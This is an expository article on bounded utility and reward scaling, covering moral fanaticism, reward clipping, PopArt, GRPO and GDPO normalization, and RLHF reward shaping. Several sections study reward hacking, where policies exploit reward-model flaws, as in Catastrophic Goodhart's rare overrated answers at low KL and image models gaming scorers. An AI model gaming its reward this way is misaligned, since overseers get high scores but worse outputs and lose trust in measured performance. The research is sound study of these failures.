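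1. Every moral theory worth including in the calculation is bounded if and only if every rational person's utility function is bounded.
2. Every rational person's utility function is bounded.
3. So every moral theory worth including is bounded.

If the conclusion is true and the limit is low enough, the stakes can't be astronomical under any theory. The first premise makes sense if a moral theory amounts to a claim about which utility function a person ought to adopt. Baker isn't sure that it does, but grants the premise for the sake of argument.

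Baker objects to the second premise because some credible moral theories, including total welfarism, are unbounded. Monton gives the example that we can always imagine one more orphan who would benefit from our decision, and whose wellbeing matters as much as anyone else's. So someone who accepts the first premise and can't rule out such theories isn't justified in asserting the second.

The other objection doesn't depend on morality. It seems rational to value each happy day as much as the last and to be neutral about risk in pursuing them, and someone with these preferences has an unbounded utility function. McGee, Russell and Isaacs would reply that such a person is open to Dutch books and money pumps. But Baker doesn't need to win that dispute, because if we are merely uncertain about the second premise, we have to give some credence to unbounded theories, and any credence above zero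 is enough for them to dominate our decisions.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that last step with Harsanyi's theorem, putting moral theories in place of people. They assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that the agent does too, and that the agent follows the theories whenever they all agree. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each:

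*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ

If one of the functions on the right is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too, except in unusual cases where theories cancel each other out. Reducing the unbounded theory's weight doesn't change this, because its stakes have no upper limit. At a weight of one in a billion, stakes a billion times higher have the same effect as the original stakes at full weight.

Philosophers who want to avoid fanaticism have to give up one of the assumptions that lead to it. A person could follow the theory they find most credible, which means not maximizing expected utility across theories. Baker suggests another option, which he calls hard externalism about decision theory. On this view, one decision rule is correct, and if that rule is bounded, people should follow it even if they doubt it.

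Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, instead attributes the problem to the way values enter the calculation. An agent should consider how much it would desire an option, supposing a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to that option. Someone could then give weight to total welfarism without adopting the values it assigns. This keeps an unbounded theory from dominating the decision only if the person's own desires level off.

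### A bound the designers don't believe in

Designers can choose which functions an agent adds up, even though nobody can choose which moral theories are credible. They can keep total welfarism among the agent's hypotheses and squash its value function into a bounded range. Every function in the sum is then bounded, so the sum is too, and the proof no longer leads to fanaticism. Designers can do this without believing that anyone's values are bounded. This is the second of Russell's two options, in which value may be unlimited but the function that guides decisions is bounded.

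The drawback of bounded scales is that they misstate what the overseer wants whenever the overseer's values are unbounded. Suppose an archivist wants an agent to rescue records from a failing disk, values each record as much as the last, and is neutral about risk. The agent can save 99 records for sure or take a 98% chance of saving a million. On the scale *v*/(*v* + 1), the first option scores 0.99 and the second 0.98, so the agent saves 99 records. The expected damage is about 980,000 records, even though the agent is certain what the archivist wants. The agent has also broken the rule that it should follow the hypotheses when they all agree, because the gamble is better under the only hypothesis it holds.

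A scale that stayed linear up to a million records would have avoided this, and designers who know roughly how large the stakes can get should make the scale linear over that range. They have more reason to be careful at the bottom of the scale than at the top, because an archivist might stop caring about extra records after the first million, but few overseers would be indifferent between losing one building and losing ten.

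Baker's objection then applies to the designers themselves. A designer who gives 1% credence to the overseer's values being unbounded, and who weighs that possibility by expected value, shouldn't impose a bound. So a bound needs a different justification, most plausibly doubts about the agent. If an assistant's hypotheses contain enormous numbers more often because of bad inference or manipulation than because the overseer has that much to lose, a cap will correct more errors than it causes. Whether this is so depends on how often and how badly the assistant goes wrong, which the philosophical arguments for and against bounded utility can't settle.

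## Reward clipping and rescaling in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers often clip or rescale the rewards, usually to keep learning stable rather than because they are unsure what an overseer wants. A neural network learns to predict future reward through many small corrections, and larger rewards produce larger corrections. Corrections that are too large wreck what the network has already learned, but it learns almost nothing if they are too small.

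### Clipping in Atari games

DQN, a Google DeepMind agent from 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels and the score. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a separate network on each game but used the same settings for all of them, including the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Scores vary widely between games, so they clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1 during training. They tested the agents on the original scores, and DQN got more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games. They acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent couldn't tell large rewards from small ones.

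Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that in Ms. Pac-Man a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25. After clipping, each is worth 1. An agent that has to choose between two pellets and one such ghost therefore takes the pellets, which earns it 1 more in clipped reward but 1,550 fewer points in the game. The agent makes this mistake without being uncertain about anything, because clipping makes it maximize how often it scores instead of how much.

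Clipping makes no difference in Pong, because every reward is already 1 or −1. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Clipping had a significantly higher mean score than the other scaling methods it compared. That result depends on the design of the games, and an office assistant would do worse if it ignored the difference between misplacing a file and losing one.

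### Rescaling instead of clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt to provide the stability of clipping without changing the task. It works on the learning targets, the numbers the network is trained to predict. Each target is the reward the agent has just received plus its estimate of the reward still to come.

1. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets.
2. It subtracts the mean from each new target and divides by the standard deviation, so the network always learns from numbers of moderate size.
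3. When the mean or standard deviation changes, it adjusts the network's last layer to compensate exactly, so that the predictions in real points stay the same.

Every normalized target lies between −√((1 − β)/β) and √((1 − β)/β), however large the reward, where β is the rate at which the running statistics update. When β is 0.0001, the limits are about −100 and 100.

PopArt bounds the corrections without changing the agent's goal. An agent trained with it still values a ghost at 1,600 points, and an assistant trained with it would still leave the shared drive alone when M is a million.

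PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games. Its median advantage in score was only 0.4 percentage points, but its mean advantage was 34, because performance rose sharply on some games and fell sharply on others. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run.

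Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the agents' short horizon. Both agents discounted future reward by 1% per step, so they optimized reward over only the next dozen or so seconds. Clipping had been hiding some of the resulting harm. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats both clipping and discounting as changes to an agent's objective, and notes that many agents don't directly optimize what their designers measure.

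Rescaling matters even more when one agent learns every game. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained on all 57 games with PopArt rescaling reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without PopArt, a similar agent barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and was close to 0% with unclipped rewards.

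PopArt doesn't make learning completely independent of reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on Catch, a simple game, with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000, which doesn't affect which strategy is best. A standard agent scored 0.99 with a multiplier of 1 and almost nothing with the other two. Adding PopArt raised the score to 0.996 with a multiplier of 1,000 but left it near the level of random play with a multiplier of 0.001.

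*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, a more recent agent that uses the same settings on all its benchmarks. When it learns how to act, DreamerV3 rescales total rewards by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles. A single extreme outcome hardly changes this gap, but it can greatly widen the range from the worst total to the best.

### A bound on each step is not a bound on the total

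DQN's clipping limits each reward separately, but the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over time. Mnih and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which means that a reward counts for 1% less with every step of delay. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step, the most it can earn in total is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

DQN's predictions show how clipped rewards add up. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, no single reward was above 1, but the network predicted a discounted total of about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks and more than 23 once the ball had broken through the wall.

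The influence bound from earlier depends on the width of the scale on which the agent compares its options, and an agent that plans ahead compares total rewards. Suppose the office assistant gives credence 0.98 to a hypothesis on which tidying the drive earns a single reward of 1, and 0.02 to one on which leaving the drive alone earns 1 at every step from now on, for a total of 100. Tidying has an expected total of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, and leaving the drive alone has 0.02 × 100 = 2. The assistant therefore leaves the drive alone, even though every reward lies between 0 and 1.

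The longer the agent looks ahead, the less protection the per-step bound gives:

| Discount factor | Largest total | Credence at which a reward of 1 per step beats a single reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1/101 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1/1,001 |
| 1 (no discounting, no end) | no limit | any above zero |

A hypothesis's influence also depends on how the designers write it down. If a tidy drive saves the overseer time every day, they could reasonably give a reward of 1 for every step the drive stays tidy. The obvious hypothesis then wins by 98 to 2. A one-off reward and a reward at every step can describe much the same wish, but the choice between them changes a hypothesis's influence by a factor of up to 100.

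Shrinking the rewards doesn't help. If the designers multiply them all by 0.01, no total can exceed 1, but the single reward for tidying also shrinks to 0.01, and the unlikely hypothesis still outweighs it by 0.02 to 0.0098. The designers could instead rescale each hypothesis's totals by their own range, but that would ignore how long a benefit lasts. They could also cap the total, called the return in reinforcement learning. With a cap of 1, a lifetime of reward counts for no more than one reward of 1, and tidying outweighs the unlikely hypothesis by 0.98 to 0.02.

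If the return is capped, the assistant gains nothing from further work once it reaches the cap. If the cap is 1 and the assistant collects 5 anyway, it can then do damage that lowers its return by 4 without lowering its capped score.

The cap also makes learning harder. Standard algorithms estimate an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next. That no longer works if a reward counts for less when the agent has already received a lot. Designers can let the agent observe its running total and, at each step, reward it with the change in the capped total. This works exactly without discounting, but the agent has more to keep track of. Designers could instead give the whole capped return at the end, but then the agent has to work out which of its many actions produced it.

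When an action's outcome is random, capping its average total reward can give a different result from capping each possible total and then averaging. If an action leads to a total of 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average total is 5, which a cap of 1 reduces to 1. Capping each outcome first gives an average of 0.5. An agent like DQN predicts only averages, so designers can't get the second result by capping its predictions. They have to retrain it on capped totals.

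### Normalizing within a group of answers

Many engineers who train language models to reason use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which rescales rewards separately for each question. The model writes a group of answers, and a program or another model gives each one a reward. The advantage of answer *i* is

A*ᵢ* = (R*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

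Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantage of the last answer in several groups of four, with and without the division.

| Rewards | Advantage of the last answer | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.73 | 0.0075 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 750,000 |
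| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

(These figures divide by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation. Some programs divide by one less, which turns 1.73 into 1.5.)

GRPO normalizes the variance of rewards separately for each question, so no advantage in a group of *G* answers can exceed √(*G* − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four. An extremely large reward therefore can't push the model any harder than an ordinary one. But GRPO also treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 1. If the rewards come from another model's judgement, a difference of 0.01 may be noise, and training acts on it at full strength. Using a new scale for every question also removes any difference in stakes between questions.

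Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticized this division by the standard deviation because it gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. When almost all the answers to a question are right or almost all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages large. They note that reinforcement learning usually normalizes over a whole batch of questions, which scales the advantages for every question by the same factor.

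*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages nearly three times as large when one answer in a group of 8 is right, and up to ten times as large in groups of 64 to 128. When half the answers are right, it only doubles them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, objects that training therefore gives the most weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, although evenly split questions carry the most information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a very small standard deviation can also make training unstable.

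The division changes what training maximizes. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that training without the division maximizes the average of *p* over the questions, where *p* is the probability that the model answers a question correctly. With the division and large groups, training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p*, a result that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces to earlier work. This curve is steep at both ends, so raising *p* from 0 to 5% or from 95% to 100% counts about four and a half times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. An overseer who just wants as many right answers as possible would count these gains equally.

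Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), that drops the division by the standard deviation. It also drops a division by the length of each answer, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing ever longer and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance. These results mostly support the change to the length term. Because the researchers tested both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much dividing by the standard deviation matters.

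### Several rewards at once

Removing the division can backfire when a model has more than one reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model to call software tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for using the right format and a reward from −3 to 3 for making the right calls. With ordinary GRPO, the model used the right format 76% of the time. Without the division it never did, although it had done so 5% of the time before training. *GDPO* attributes this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that when a group's answers differ only in format, their rewards have a small spread, and dividing by that spread had been amplifying the differences.

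GRPO adds the rewards together before normalizing them, which can hide differences between answers. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn up to two rewards of 1. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so earning both rewards counts twice as much as earning one. It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch. On a tool-calling task, GDPO raised the share of answers in the right format to 81% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

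*Decomposer* (2026) points out that one reward can dominate just because it varies more than the others. Normalizing each reward separately also prevents this. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish answers that reach the same total reward in different ways. This is a defect only if the weights in the total are wrong. If they match the overseer's trade-offs, two answers with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage.

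GDPO can override such trade-offs. Suppose four answers get these rewards:

| Answer | Reward A | Reward B | Total | Sum after separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.15 |

Answer 4 has a far higher total reward than answer 1, but they tie once each reward is normalized separately, because a lead of 0.01 on one reward now counts as much as a lead of 1 on the other. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that separate normalization still implicitly weights the rewards. If the rewards were rival hypotheses about what an overseer wants, this would be the same mistake that made the assistant delete the only copy of a file.

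Putting two rewards on the same bounded scale doesn't give them equal influence over training. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with two rewards of 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Staying short is easier than being right, so their smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness at first fell. In a larger model, reducing the weight on length to three-quarters or a half hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only reducing it to a quarter had a clear effect.

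The designers cared more about correctness than length, and they conveyed this more reliably by giving the length reward only for correct answers than by adjusting the reward weights. With this change, the larger model's accuracy under GDPO on a hard mathematics competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### One ceiling for every prompt

A fixed ceiling raises a further problem when tasks differ in how much reward an honest attempt can earn. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, studied models that generate images from written prompts. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts with a reward model, a network trained to predict how much people will like an image, and found that the highest scores differed from prompt to prompt. Many training methods nevertheless use a single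 target C for all prompts and minimize

loss = C − (weighted sum of the rewards)

Ba and colleagues argue that this encourages reward hacking, in which the scores go up while the images get worse. If C is higher than any good image for a prompt can score, the loss keeps pushing the model to exceed what a good image can score, which it can only do by exploiting flaws in the reward models. In their experiments, one reward model's flaws led to oversaturated colours and vertical stripes.

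In this formula, C is a target, not a cap. Subtracting the rewards from 1 or from 1,000 gives the same loss up to a constant, so training pushes the model toward higher rewards equally hard in either case, however high the rewards already are. The argument therefore shows the danger of having no effective cap. A real cap would stop rewarding the model for scoring above it, but a single cap would fit some prompts badly. Suppose the best honest image scores 0.7 on one prompt and 0.9 on another. A cap of 0.9 lets the model gain 0.2 by cheating on the first prompt, while a cap of 0.7 removes any incentive to improve images beyond that score on the second.

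Ba and colleagues instead set a target for each prompt. Before training, the model generates 50 images per prompt, and the method keeps each image unless another scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new images towards those of this set. During training, a separate AI model checks for signs of reward hacking and removes any reward model that seems to be causing it. Once only reliable reward models remain, the targets can rise as the images improve.

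They compared the methods by the share of images that beat the original model's on all four rewards:

| Method | Images better on all four rewards |
|---|---|
| One target for all prompts (best of four weightings) | 13.4% |
| A target for each prompt, combining the rewards | 13.7% |
| A target for each prompt and each reward | 10.8% |
| Full method | 17.1% |

Separate targets for each prompt made little difference alone. Human judges preferred the full method's images to those of the strongest single-target version about 80% of the time. Much of the improvement seems to come from removing bad reward models. When Ba and colleagues used the per-prompt sets without removing any reward models, only 7.4% of images improved on all four rewards. Adding the removal step raised that to 14.9%.

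## Bounded rewards in training on human feedback

Flawed reward models cause similar trouble in training chat assistants. People can't grade every answer a language model writes during training, so developers collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to a prompt. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model, called the policy, write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the reward model's score is a proxy reward for what people want.

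Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. A 1-point lead gives a predicted chance of 73%, and a 4-point lead gives 98%. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every answer's score leaves all the predictions unchanged.

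Reward model scores are noisy. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for a single answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this variation is harmless, because each model has its own zero point. The gap between a good and a bad answer varied less, with an average variance of 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

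To stop the policy from exploiting such errors, developers usually penalize it for moving away from the model it started as. Training maximizes

average score − β × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and average this over the answers the new policy writes. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all scores lie on a scale of width B, no answer can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as before. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. Without a bound on the scores, there is no limit.

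### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when the KL penalty protects against a faulty reward model. They treat the score as true usefulness plus an error. The answer depends on how fast the chance of a very large error falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*, and light-tailed otherwise.

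They proved that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. To build such a policy, we pick a high threshold *t* and make answers that score above *t* appear with probability 10/*t*. The average score then rises by about 10 or more, however high the threshold is. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the starting model's chance of exceeding *t* was 1/*t*³, and for a light tail, where it was e⁻ᵗ.

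| Threshold *t* | New share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get its 10 points while diverging very little from the starting model, by writing a vastly overrated answer once in a million tries. The other 999,999 answers are as good as they were before training. If usefulness is light-tailed, any gain in average usefulness vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

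The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect an ordinary KL penalty to more often let both the score and the divergence grow. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because a policy that has already found overrated answers can then raise its score more by making those answers more extreme than by keeping the rest good.

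A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues point out, because a bounded score has no tail. As with de Blanc's theorem, though, the result holds for any bound, however large. Every language model's scores are already bounded, since a model with a limited context length can write only finitely many answers. A ceiling of 1,000 still allows the first row of the table, where the average score rises by 10 points at a divergence of 0.15. On a scale from 0 to 1, writing a hacked answer 1% of the time can raise the average by at most 0.01.

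The designers also have to bound each score before averaging. Suppose one answer in 10,000 scores 100,000 and the rest score 0. The average is 10, and σ(10) is 0.99995, so applying σ to the average gives this policy nearly the maximum reward. If the designers apply σ to each score first, the hacked answers add only 0.00005 to an average of 0.5. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding the average can be worse than leaving it unbounded. Once the average score is high, raising it further barely increases σ, so the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence towards zero, and average usefulness falls back to its starting level.

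They also warn that clipping would leave a trading agent indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### What the tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were also light-tailed. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above the average. Llama was so unlikely to write this string that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 while raising the average score by less than 0.03 points.

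Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also note that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavy tails, they raised each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 1 stays at 1 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so the reward model makes the same mistakes about which answers are better.

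Changing the reward scale was enough to ruin training. With a KL penalty, the policy's score on a second, stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed. Results were much steadier with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes more heavily any policy that makes a single answer far more likely. Heavy tails also appeared without being deliberately introduced when Zhang and colleagues trained a model specifically to exploit a reward model's flaws.

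Light tails don't guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues proved that usefulness grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and if usefulness has no upper limit. They doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. The noise has light tails and averages zero, yet almost all the highest scores go to mediocre answers that happened to get a large positive error.

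*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a similar case for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and submits the one with the highest score. Suppose correct answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, all normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, more samples help at first and then hurt. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

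N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, that is about 3,000 samples. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 reduces the number to about 7.

Bounding the scores can't help here, because best-of-N uses only their order, and a sigmoid preserves that order. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) used scores scaled to between 0 and 1 and sampled up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As the number of samples grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the score of the chosen answer kept rising. They also estimated the shape of the upper tail of the scores for 500 prompts and found that it varied widely between prompts. On their bounded scale, a "heavy" tail means that many answers score near the maximum, which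 is almost the opposite of what Kwa and colleagues mean by the term.

### A sigmoid on each score

In reinforcement learning, unlike in best-of-N, the size of each reward affects how much training changes the model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of changing the reward model's score before training on it. Its experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and makes an answer more likely if that answer earns more reward than the critic predicted.

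Their own method has three steps:

1. The starting model writes a reference answer to the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores both answers, and the designers subtract the reference score from the policy's score.
3. They apply the sigmoid to the difference.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sigmoid of the difference between the two answers' rewards is the reward model's predicted chance that a person would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. At the start of training, the two answers are about equally good, so the difference is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and the policy learns fastest.

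Fu and colleagues trained on about 33,000 prompts and then tested each policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the policy's answers were better than the starting model's, with a correction for length, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. These results are from the revised version of the paper. In the table, *r* is the raw score, and *m* and *s* are its running mean and standard deviation during training.

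| Method | Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | *r* | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardizing | (*r* − *m*)/*s* | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Mean-and-spread clipping | *r*, limited to between *m* − *s* and *m* + *s* | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(*r* − a high reference score) | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max | (*r* − lowest so far)/(highest so far − lowest so far) | 67.0% | 1,159 |
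| Centered sigmoid | σ(*r* − reference score) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

A win rate near zero means that training ruined the model's ability to answer requests. One policy trained on raw scores was asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace and produced a stream of technical-sounding words with almost no meaning. Another was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, but it described Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

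When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass through the data, the win rate held steady under the centered sigmoid but fell under min-max. A single reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

The KL penalty can't explain this success. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005, and at that value the limit of e^(B/β) allows an answer to become more than 10⁸⁶ times as likely. They attribute the success to a steadier critic, and their measurements show much smaller critic errors with bounded rewards. But their theorem on this point is weak, because it only limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their discount factor γ of 0.999.

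The sigmoid also flattens in the range where the predicted preference is unreliable. The predicted preference roughly matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but above that, higher scores no longer meant better answers, so saturation loses little useful information. Moving from 0.8 to the ceiling can add only another 0.2 to the policy's reward.

### Why clipping failed

Mean-and-spread clipping also keeps every reward inside a window, which is never wider than two standard deviations, but it did no better than no shaping. Judging from the formula, this may be because the window moves with the running mean, although the experiments don't isolate that cause.

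Suppose the standard deviation stays at 1. At the start the mean is 0, so rewards lie between −1 and 1. The mean rises as the policy finds higher-scoring answers. Once it reaches 10, rewards lie between 9 and 11, and an answer that scores 11 earns 2 more than one that scores 9. With a fixed ceiling of 1, both would earn 1 and training would not favor either one. The moving range limits how much more one answer can earn than others scored at the same time, but an answer that scores above the current mean always earns more than an average one.

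Other results from Fu and colleagues fit this explanation. Standardizing, which also subtracts the running mean, failed too. A fixed ceiling on the raw score substantially reduced reward hacking, and lower ceilings helped more. Min-max has no fixed ceiling either, but it divides by a range that grows as scores climb. If the range grows from 10 to 40, one more raw point adds 0.025 to the reward instead of 0.1, while the KL penalty stays the same. That would slow reward hacking without stopping it, which matches the decline in the second pass.

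A bounded reward can still fail if it is concentrated on the wrong range of scores. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid, bounded between 0 and 1 and shifted so that it reached 0.5 only when an answer scored 3 points above the reference. The policy learned slowly at first and later began to hack the reward. Almost all of the available reward was for scores so high that they no longer tracked quality.

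The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor. Its centre is the 85th percentile of a normal curve fitted to the reference scores. An answer 5 points above the centre gets −0.007 and one 5 points below gets −5.007, so the reward changes much more below the centre than above it. According to Fu and colleagues, its designers intended it for combining several rewards. When log-sigmoids are added together, one very low score can outweigh any number of high ones. This might suit a designer who wants every requirement met, but it also lets one faulty reward model give any answer a low total.

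### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between the centered sigmoid and raw scores on another dataset with four language models. Under PPO, raw scores eventually reduced Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and made Llama3.1-8B collapse, while the sigmoid kept both stable. Qwen3-4B never collapsed, and the sigmoid did not clearly help it. Two of the researchers judged 200 of the comparisons by hand and got win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

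The effect was weaker with GRPO, which has no critic and rescales rewards within each group of answers. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% during training. With the sigmoid it still fell, but only to near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%). Fu and colleagues think this supports their view that much of the benefit comes from a steadier critic.

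GRPO's rescaling may also undo much of the sigmoid's compression. Suppose four answers score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes their rewards into the range from 0.982 to 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.007. The top answer gets an advantage of 0.91, about two-thirds of the 1.34 it would get from the raw scores, so training still pushes the policy towards it.

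In their experiments, the sigmoid barely improved the best policy reached during training. Its main advantage was keeping the policy good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. A simpler method that trains directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model, often did as well or better.

### Averaging ten reward models

An ensemble of several reward models is closer than a single reward model to an agent with several hypotheses about what its overseer wants. If a designer gives ten models equal weight, each has a credence of 0.1. If the models score answers from 0 to 1, each can shift the comparison of two answers by at most 0.1.

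Suppose nine models score answer A at 2 and answer B at 0, and the tenth scores A at 0 and B at 50. The raw averages are 1.8 for A and 5 for B, so the ensemble picks B because of one model. Applying a sigmoid to each score before averaging changes the averages to 0.84 for A and 0.55 for B, so the ensemble picks A.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 50 points means odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 that a person would prefer B. No collection of human comparisons could support such confidence, so there is good reason to distrust that 50. In this case, the fact that the scores come from human comparisons is enough to justify a bound.

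Now suppose nine models score A at 12 and B at 8, and the tenth scores A at 0 and B at 1. The raw averages are 10.8 for A and 7.3 for B, so the ensemble picks A, which seems right. Applying the sigmoid before averaging reverses the choice. For the nine models, σ(12) and σ(8) differ by only 0.0003, while for the tenth, σ(1) is 0.23 higher than σ(0). The averages become 0.950 for A and 0.973 for B, so the ensemble picks B, even though nine models score A four points higher and only one scores B higher, by one point.

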